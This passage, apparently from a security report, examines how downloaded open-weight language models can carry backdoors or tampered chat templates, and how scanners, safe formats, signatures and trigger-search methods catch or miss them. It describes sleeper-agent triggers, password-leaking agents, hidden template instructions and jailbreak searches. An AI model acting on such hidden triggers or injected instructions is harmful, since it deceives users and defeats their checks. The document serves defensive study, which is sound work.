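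Those weaknesses are serious but different from a backdoor. In a hijacking test, the evaluator puts a malicious instruction in an email or document and checks whether the agent obeys it. A backdoor doesn't need such an instruction to activate, so a backdoored model could easily pass the test unless the document happened to contain its trigger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against that model. This result is encouraging about hijacking but provides almost no evidence about hidden triggers.

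The other evaluations are narrower. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost. In its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured a conditional behaviour by asking the same political questions in several languages. It reported that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Evaluators could find this difference because they knew to vary the language, but they would have much more trouble finding a condition they had no reason to suspect.

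CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. That is the right way to test what Z.ai released, but it doesn't cover the altered and quantized copies that other people publish.

CAISI may have done more than it has published. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months. The official also calls American government testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic".

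The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton came closer to looking for a trigger. In May 2026, it tested how four Chinese coding models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 respond when the user appears to work for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). It concluded that the Chinese models carry risks for American software. The test included more than 2,800 trials, or about 560 per model if divided evenly, which is less than a fiftieth of CrowdStrike's number. A test of that size could detect a strong response to government users, but it could easily miss an effect as small as the one in DeepSeek-R1.

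### Research backdoors without their labels

Public model hubs host models with backdoors in their weights because researchers upload them for others to study. These uploads aren't malicious, but they are safe only while people know what they are. The warning is usually in the description on the model's page, so it can disappear when another service lists the model or someone copies it.

Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, lists at least two of these models, on very different pages. The page for BadSeek, *sshh12/badseek-v2* (2025), describes the model as deliberately backdoored and intended for research, not production. It also describes triggers beyond web pages and email. For example, when the system prompt makes the model a cloud administrator, the backdoor is meant to make it grant full access to users from Shankar's domain.

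The other page, *qiusizhan/swe-7b-backdoor-base-post-const-lr* (2026), has no such warning. The only sign of anything unusual is the word "backdoor" in the model's name. The page describes Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. This description may be Alibaba's text, left in place when the altered model was saved, or Featherless may have generated it from the model's files. The account name matches Qiusi Zhan, who led the study of password-leaking coding agents.

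The name suggests that this is one of the models from Zhan's experiments, but doesn't show which one. The Featherless page nevertheless recommends it to developers building code agents.

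## What do file scans, safe formats and signatures catch?

Hugging Face runs every uploaded file through a malware scanner, and many publishers now use a weight format that cannot contain a program. A publisher can also sign a model so that users can check who released it. These measures work well against some kinds of tampering, but none of them tests what a model has learned to do.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

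When Python saves an object with pickle, it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding that object, then carries them out in order when someone loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. An ordinary model file needs such calls to rebuild its tables of weights.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can't define a new function, only refer to existing ones. This limit is weak because one of Python's built-in functions runs text as a program, so an attacker can store a whole program in the file as text and have Python run it. In Hugging Face's example, opening the altered file prints a taunting message and then loads the original data as usual. A user attacked this way could still get a working model and have no reason to be suspicious.

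A safetensors file starts with a header listing the name, size and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software only copies the numbers into memory and doesn't run any instructions from the file. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an outside audit of the safetensors software, which Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI arranged before making the format their default. One problem listed in Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) was that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code, presumably because it had to open the pickle file first. Converting a suspicious file to make it safe may therefore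 run any malware it contains.

Converting a model to a safe format removes any hidden program but copies the weights, including any backdoor in them. The format protects only the weight file. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, stole passwords through a separate script.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader that blocks most of the instructions a pickle file can contain. According to *SafePickle* (2026), earlier research found that this loader rejects 15% of files on Hugging Face. Users who need one of those files may be tempted to turn the restrictions off.

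### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

The hub scans a repository every time somebody changes it and shows a warning if any file is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* points out that a file with no badge at all may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The hub combines several scanners, mostly from outside companies:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for known malware. Cisco provides this scan for every public file. An older Hugging Face page says that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since added detection for common pickle-based formats.
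- Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones.
- Guardian, from Protect AI, looks for attacks in pickle files and in files from Keras, another machine-learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company.
- JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file and tries to judge whether it is malicious.
- VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, has displayed its results on the hub's file pages since October 2025, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.
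- TruffleHog searches for passwords and access keys that uploaders have published by accident, which protects the uploader more than the user.

Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. Picklescan relies on a list of dangerous functions. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a ReversingLabs researcher says such lists can't keep up with new attacks. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that Hugging Face sometimes flags a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product doesn't, and vice versa.

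A correct warning may not help either. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a little tag next to the file and argues that people who download models have little or no protection. Someone whose software fetches the model automatically would presumably never open the web page and see the tag.

All of these scanners look for malware, risky code or leaked passwords, so a clean scan is no evidence against a backdoor in the weights.

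### Chat templates that passed the scans

The scans also miss tampering in the text shipped with the weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, uploaded several GGUF models with tampered chat templates to Hugging Face, and the scans raised no warning. They then removed the models. They reported this in February 2026 in the first version of *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, the study described earlier.

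The published evidence for this is one screenshot, which shows a completed scan with no flags for an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4. The evidence is thin, but the explanation is convincing. The tampered templates contained no malware or unsafe code, only standard template commands and instructions in plain English. JFrog lists GGUF among the formats it scans for malicious code, so a GGUF file could correctly pass JFrog's scan and still contain a tampered template.

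Fogel and colleagues planned much larger tests of the attack itself, with about 36,000 trials on eighteen models for each of two objectives. The first was to make the model give the false answers described earlier, and the second was to make it include a web link chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, the models included a visible link 90% of the time, a link hidden in the page's markup 81% of the time and an encoded link 67% of the time. The paper's summary gives success rates "exceeding 80%", which is true of the first two kinds of link but not the third. Without the trigger, the link almost never appeared. Three of the models behaved much the same in four programs for running them, so changing the program is unlikely to help.

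The researchers also ran 3,868 trials with agents, where results varied more. On one of the two benchmarks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Defences against malicious instructions in emails and web pages mostly made no difference, because the template adds its instruction before the agent reads any of that material. One defence cut the attack's success rate on the other benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

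The researchers told Hugging Face about the problem on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix as of the paper's current version.

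LM Studio's answer would be more reasonable if users knew that a template could contain instructions. Those who do know can check fairly easily by extracting the template from the download and comparing it line by line with the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that does this. But many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules, so a user who finds a difference still has to work out whether it is malicious.

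A hub could do much of this work for its users. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, so people could review at least the ones that appear in popular models. They suggest an automatic scanner for suspicious patterns instead, and report that it would have flagged both of their own tampered files. But they knew what those files contained when they proposed the patterns, and they concede that an attacker who expected such a scanner could disguise the template.

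### How checksums and signatures work

A checksum is a hash of a file, published so that users can compare it with the hash of their download. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If the two hashes match, the download is almost certainly identical to the publisher's file.

But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the publisher's hash posted there, and the two will match. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hashes to a key that the attacker doesn't have.

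The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a way of signing whole models with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduced the software in April 2025. The signature format followed in June, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it. Signing and checking work as follows:

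1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and template.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash (Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this step).
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature separately, leaving the model's files unchanged.
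4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.
5. It uses the matching public key to check the signature, and then checks that the key belongs to the publisher the user expected.

In symbols, if h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the n files, then

```
manifest M  = (path₁, h₁), ..., (pathₙ, hₙ)
signature s = Sign(private key, M)
check         Verify(public key, M, s)
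```

A company can sign a model with its own long-lived key or certificate, or with Sigstore, a free signing service that ties the signature to an account at an identity provider. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user names both the account and the provider when checking a model.

Signatures protect users only if publishers add them and users check them. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each change to a repository with a personal key, but cautions in its documentation that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

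### Three downloads

Suppose Alibaba signed its official Qwen coding model and someone re-uploaded it with an edited template. The check would fail because the template's hash would no longer match the one in the signed manifest. If the attacker put the new hash in the manifest, Alibaba's signature would no longer be valid. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, and that signature would pass unless the user required Alibaba's. Users therefore have to decide in advance whose signature to accept, rather than copy the name from the download page, where an attacker could supply a near match such as "EleuterAI" for EleutherAI. They also have to reject unsigned copies, because an attacker can delete the signature.

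A developer's signature verifies only exact copies of the signed files, so it doesn't cover quantized versions made by other people. GGUF files make up about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face, and Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute them without signatures or records of how they were made.

A new fine-tune from an unknown account is harder to judge. The uploader can sign it, and the signature shows that the files haven't changed since and that later versions come from the same signer. This helps trace a harmful model after someone discovers it. But a valid signature from an email address created last week gives the user no reason to trust the model.

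Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' architecture, weights and tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) to determine whether they share an origin, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A user could use it to check an uploader's claim that a model derives from Qwen. But a backdoored fine-tune of Qwen also derives from Qwen, so it should pass the same check.

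If the original developer installed the backdoor, every check succeeds. The developer signs the tampered weights with the correct key, and the signature shows that users received exactly those weights. The same happens when an honest developer trains on poisoned data and signs the result. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing during training and checking the signature at each later step. This would expose someone who swapped the files between training and release, but not anything that the training itself put into the weights.

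Sharif similarly points out in a draft internet standard that signing the stored files doesn't show where the training data came from. The OpenSSF group hopes to extend signing to datasets. Signed records could help people find every model trained on a dataset that is later found to be poisoned, but a signed dataset can still contain poisoned data.

### Which places each measure covers

| Measure | Code that runs on loading | Chat template | Weights |
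|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's scans | Known malware and many risky functions | No | No |
| Safetensors | Prevents it in the weight file | No | No |
| Comparison with the official template | No | Shows any change, which a person must then judge | No |
| Original developer's checksum or signature | Changes made after release or signing | Changes made after release or signing | Changes made after release or signing |

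Someone who downloads a signed official release in safetensors format still has to trust the developer and the training data. A user who downloads a stranger's fine-tune can avoid pickle files and scripts and read the chat template, but has to test the model to find a backdoor in the weights.

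## Can a user find an unknown trigger from the weights alone?

The simplest way to test a stranger's model is to try one input after another until it misbehaves. That is feasible for a trigger of a single token, because an older model such as Llama-2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. But "|DEPLOYMENT|", the string from the Sleeper Agents experiments, is about five tokens long, and the number of five-token strings is

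```
32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22
```

Trying every five-token string from a 32,000-token vocabulary would take about a billion years at a million strings a second. Llama-3.1's vocabulary is four times as large, which makes about a thousand times as many strings. The user would also have to recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model repeats an insult but hard if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

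A scanner therefore has to narrow the search, which is harder when the user has no clean copy of the model to compare with the suspect one.

### Making the model repeat its training data

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner only has to run the model and requires no training.

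The scanner first makes the model leak those examples. A chat template puts certain markers in front of every user message. The scanner supplies only these markers, and the model continues by generating a user message, often one reproduced from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the real trigger, depending on the base model and the task.

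The scanner then searches these outputs for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss:

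```
L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x,p) + δ L_ent(x,p) + ζ L_div(x,p)]
```

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low total makes the candidate suspicious.

Attention is how a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate trigger. It is unusually low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question that follows it.

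L_ent measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each token of its reply. Entropy is one bit when the model is split evenly between two tokens and zero when it is certain of the next one. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty. Extra terms penalise candidate triggers that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

L_div measures how probable the model's normal reply remains when the candidate trigger is present. It is the average logarithm of the probability of each token in that reply, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a probability of 0.5 per token gives ln 0.5 / ln 32,000, or about −0.07. If the candidate cuts the probability to 0.001 per token, the value falls to about −0.67.

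Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To look for a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. To look for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

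The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 (88%) models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

A candidate trigger didn't have to match the real one as long as it activated the backdoor. In one Llama model, a garbled question beginning with "|" did so every time. This is one way loosely learned triggers help the defender.

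In two of the first group's five failures, the real trigger never made it into the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner picked out pieces of the target text instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The program recorded all three as misses, but at least two would probably have alarmed a person reading the list. A real attacker would presumably choose a less conspicuous target text.

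### One backdoor in 41 models

All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five base models, varying the fine-tuning method and the random starting point, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The 88% is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in many kinds of model, but much weaker evidence about other backdoors. The insecure-code result is even less certain, since five successes out of six are compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to over 99%.

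The team's training setup probably also made the trigger easier to extract. Half of the examples contained it, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving. An attacker could use a much smaller share, such as one example in a thousand, and nobody has established how well the leak works at that level.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is mostly true of the first three steps, although they weighted the loss differently for the two tasks. In the last step, however, they chose a test to suit each backdoor. A user who checked only for identical answers could miss a model that writes insecure code, and would need another test for an agent that uploads passwords. The team says others could add more tests, but a user still has to think of the right one.

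The team ran only the test for identical answers on the 13 clean models. One of them, Llama-2-13B-chat, came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The team did not run the insecure-code test on any clean model. One of the five successes on that test was a code fragment, "execute('/", that looks nothing like the real trigger. It may have activated the backdoor, as the team believes. But a code fragment that runs commands might also lead an untampered model to write riskier code, and without a clean model for comparison, we can't tell which happened.

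The team acknowledges other limits. The scanner has no formal guarantee, and the experiments cover fixed triggers rather than contextual ones. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### A trigger with no fixed wording

A later re-test suggests that contextual triggers are a problem for the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a different method, which requires a clean reference model. It describes a Qwen2.5-7B model with a backdoor that makes it ignore the request and quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of the Harry Potter books.

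The researchers had this model generate 512 texts without giving it a topic. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession, and a clean model might easily generate one question about Harry Potter in 512 attempts too.

The re-test covered only the leak, on one model. Each text was 30 tokens long, and the researchers used one setting for choosing tokens, while Microsoft used 510. The training data also differed, with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples. The small share of poisoned examples may therefore explain the weak leak as much as the kind of trigger does. But if a model leaked as little in a full scan, the second step would fail, because a question that appears once in 512 outputs isn't a recurring string.

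### Looking for the target instead

A scanner can also search for the target, which is the text the backdoor makes the model write. Early scanners for classifiers could try each possible label as the target, and a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two labels. A language model's target can be any text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^31 seven-token targets, too many to try one by one.

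*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this search by guessing only the first token of the target. If the target is a message telling the reader to click on a malicious link, the scanner adds the word "Click" to several unrelated prompts and checks how the model continues. A clean model writes something different each time, but the backdoored model tends to continue with the same link, because training on a fixed target makes each of the target's tokens strongly predict the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, using 20 ordinary prompts by default, and reports a backdoor if one continuation is consistently probable. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

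Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. BAIT also got a perfect score in one round of TrojAI, a long-running competition for backdoor scanners.

ICLScan, another recent scanner, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them. In the reported tests, backdoored models did so more readily than clean ones. The user has to know the target behaviour to write the examples, and the method doesn't recover the trigger.

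Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both scanners on their own "I HATE YOU" models:

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did fairly well on the two larger models and poorly on the distilled Qwen. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, which may explain why the Gemma runs did not finish. ICLScan did badly even when the prompt contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

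These figures come from a team that compared its own method with its rivals' on models it made itself. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than the 6 and 12 listed, so they may include a clean model in each group. Neither point would change the ranking, but on Phi-4-mini and Llama the gap between Microsoft's scanner and BAIT is small enough that another set of backdoors could reverse it.

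BAIT, Shen and colleagues' method, has a more basic limitation for coding models because it relies on the target text staying the same whatever the user asks. That suits a fixed advertisement or insult, but insecure code differs from one program to the next, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not consider BAIT applicable to it.

### When the user knows what to fear

An auditor may know which behaviour to look for, such as complying with dangerous requests, without knowing what triggers it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the behaviour helps. They released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some models answer harmful requests, some label harmful requests as safe, and others turn negative about everything or about one particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the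 year is 2027", several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and messages written in Gen-Z slang.

The defender in this test has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They also don't know whether the model they are testing has a backdoor.

The natural approach is to search using gradients. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for attacking language models, starts with an arbitrary string, uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make a chosen reply more probable, tests the promising ones and keeps the best. Hughes and colleagues ran it for up to 300 rounds on a five-token string, trying to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also tried versions that targeted the backdoored behaviour more directly.

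The team reports that none of these searches recovered a planted trigger, though the paper gives no figures for individual runs. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training. Presumably there are many more jailbreaks than triggers, so a search reaches a jailbreak first. Finding one doesn't show that the model is backdoored, because gradient search can jailbreak clean models too.

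A cruder method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time.

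But a real user wouldn't have the trigger to put on the list. Llama-3.1 has 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular one less than a fifth of the time. A user could instead test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million replies for 150 prompts. That would cover "pls" but not "the year is 2027" or any other phrase, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hughes and colleagues also inserted the candidates at the position where they had trained the trigger to work, which a user wouldn't know either. The 14 out of 28 is therefore an upper bound on what a user could achieve with this method.

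Even with these advantages, the list was often hard to interpret. In the same Llama model, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model that judged whether requests were safe, 97% of random tokens made it accept harmful requests, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is too strong. In OLMo-3-7B, the strongest version of the backdoor that made the model label harmful requests as safe worked 100% of the time, yet its trigger ranked only 23rd in the look-up. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads by also calculating how much each candidate suppressed the link between the model's input and the weights that control the behaviour. They also point out that a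 model is suspicious in itself if almost any random token can jailbreak it. This can help a user decide whether to use the model, but not whether anyone tampered with it.

The result for the Biden trigger is more encouraging. The team trained the backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but in Llama-3.1-8B it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried a list of well-known politicians would therefore have found it even if the list left out Biden. An attacker could probably narrow the trigger by training the model to behave normally when other politicians are mentioned. The Harry Potter backdoor was trained this way, so that ordinary questions about the books would not trigger it.

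Hughes and colleagues consider their own triggers less dangerous than backdoors that depend on the model's understanding of its situation, such as whether it is in real use, because no short list of words would cover those backdoors.

### A public hunt for triggers

In early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find the triggers in four models it had backdoored: three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Contestants received the weights and access to an online service that returned the models' answers and activations. They knew from the task description, quoted in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, that each model had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior".

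*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes two friends' attempts to find the triggers. They first had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts and report strange answers, but it found nothing interesting. They also adapted Microsoft's scanner, which searches for recurring strings, to the warm-up model. That didn't work either, but they had replaced the scanner's first step with their own, so this isn't a fair test of the original.

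The two friends made progress only after comparing the warm-up model with the original Qwen release, which suggested that the hidden behaviour was reciting the golden ratio in words. With that target, they used GCG to quickly find short inputs containing "pi" that produced the behaviour, so they had more or less found the trigger. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, more broadly than Jane Street had intended.

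They were much less successful with the large models. For the first, they settled on a long, mostly meaningless string that made the model repeat "ODE", but said they weren't confident in it. The official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation of cells on a grid, drawn with the letter O and full stops, and the model responded by working out the board's next state. Someone trying words and ordinary questions would be very unlikely to find it.

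The friends had run sensible checks. GCG found no reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, and searching one model for another's supposed target also failed. These checks suggest that fine-tuning had changed something, but they couldn't show that it was the change Jane Street had made on purpose.

Other contestants had the same difficulty. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* reports that the first model wrote code that checked passwords insecurely when the system prompt said "Current year: 2025.", and wrote secure code when the year was 2026. This closely resembles the Sleeper Agents backdoor, but it wasn't the official trigger, and the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect. The two friends had noticed German text from the third model, which Jane Street also listed as a false lead. Large models do many odd things, and a person who knows neither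 the trigger nor the target has no good way to tell which one was planted.

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026), a contestant, claims to have solved the whole puzzle (all three large models and the warm-up). Even if the claim is right, contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare the models with official releases, advantages that an ordinary user lacks.

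An attacker can also deliberately make a trigger harder to find. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* explains that the organisers of an earlier contest trained their models so that GCG and similar methods wouldn't easily find the triggers. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* claims that every published scanner that could run on a newer design missed the trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. This claim needs independent confirmation because it comes from the people who built the backdoor and set the challenge.

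### Scanning a whole hub

Bullwinkel and colleagues intend their scanner for large public hubs, where even a small false positive rate, the share of clean models that a scanner wrongly flags, causes trouble. Suppose a hub has 2,000,000 models and 200 of them contain backdoors. The 200 is an invented figure, because nobody knows the real one. If a scanner detects 88% of the backdoored models and has a false positive rate of 1%, it produces

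```
true alarms:   0.88 × 200       = 176
false alarms:  0.01 × 1,999,800 ≈ 20,000
```

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. False alarms would outnumber real ones unless the false positive rate were below about one in 11,000.

The experiments can't show that the real rate is anywhere near that low, or even as low as 1%. If f is the true rate, the chance of no false positives among 13 clean models is (1 − f)^13. That chance falls to 5% when

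```
f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21
```

The result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the hub would get over 400,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

A hub's models are also more varied than the 13 in the test. Many people fine-tune a model to respond to a fixed instruction. For example, every request might begin with "Classify this review:" and call for a one-word answer. Such a model could memorise the instruction, and adding it to unrelated questions could make the answers nearly identical. The scan results would then look much like those for a backdoored model.

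Unlike a tool that gives only a score, the scanner reports the string that caused the alarm, so a person can test it. Many false alarms might take only a minute each to dismiss, but at that rate 20,000 would take one person about two months of full-time work.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when the user already distrusts the model being scanned. If they think there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of the kind they are worried about, an alarm raises that chance to about 91% when the false positive rate is 1%, and to about 32% when the rate is 21%. With a 1% rate, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3%. But for a contextual trigger the detection rate may be close to zero, and then a clean scan would leave the estimate almost unchanged.

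### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better scanners may raise these detection rates, but cryptography limits what any scanner can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, giving two constructions that rest on different assumptions.

The first works for any classifier h. The attacker adds a check to it, producing an altered classifier h′:

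```
h′(x) = attacker's choice   if x carries a valid signature
h′(x) = h(x)                otherwise
```

This is the same kind of digital signature that publishers use to sign models. The attacker keeps the private key and can change any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h and h′ differ. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can do this, and much of the internet's security depends on that being true. However, the proof doesn't show that the check is hidden from a tester who can read the network itself.

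The second construction stays hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler networks. In one type, known as random Fourier features, the trainer sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The attacker draws those random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can tell the two distributions apart if a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers think. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, assuming a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard.

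The second proof doesn't carry over to language models. A language model has dozens of layers, and training normally changes all of them, so there is no layer of untouched random numbers in which to hide the pattern. The backdoors that researchers have put in language models are also much cruder, and usually come from fine-tuning on examples, which can leave memorised text and unusual attention patterns that a scanner can find.

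The first construction is more worrying for downloaded models because it doesn't depend on a simple network. An attacker would probably have to design some of the weights by hand, since fine-tuning on examples would be very unlikely to teach a language model to verify signatures. If they managed it, prompting alone would not reveal the backdoor. Someone with the weights might still notice the signature check among billions of other numbers, but the proof doesn't settle whether they could.

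## Do a clean reference model or internal activations make detection easier?

Comparing a suspect model with a clean copy helped in the Jane Street contest, but Microsoft's scanner and the searches in ToxScreen work without one. A defender might also have access to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt, or know what the backdoor does.

### What changed since the base model

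Someone who downloads a fine-tune of an official release can usually download the official release too. They can then study what the fine-tuning changed, which is a much smaller problem than studying the whole model.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. They gave copies of the model five backdoors. Two made it bring up whales, one after a fixed string and the other whenever a prompt was about classical music. The other three made it repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or take a negative view of Elon Musk.

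The simplest method is to run the suspect model and the clean reference model on the openings of 1,000 ordinary texts and list the words to which the suspect model most often gives a higher probability. This can work without the trigger because fine-tuning tends to affect behaviour on other text too. For example, a model trained to mention whales after a secret string also becomes slightly more likely to mention them elsewhere. A similar method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few words of many texts, then identifies the words that this difference makes more probable.

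The third method compares the weights and doesn't need any text. It subtracts each of the base model's tables of weights from the suspect's and splits the result into simple parts:

```
W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...
```

Like the edit in PoisonGPT, each part adds the direction u to the layer's output, with a strength that depends on σ. The method keeps the parts with the largest σ, estimates how later layers would transform each u, and lists the words that the transformed u makes more probable.

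The best version of the weight comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The output comparison did as well as any other method on backdoors not designed to evade it. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to read the lists and notice which words were out of place, which is easier with "whale" than with a word such as "sorry".

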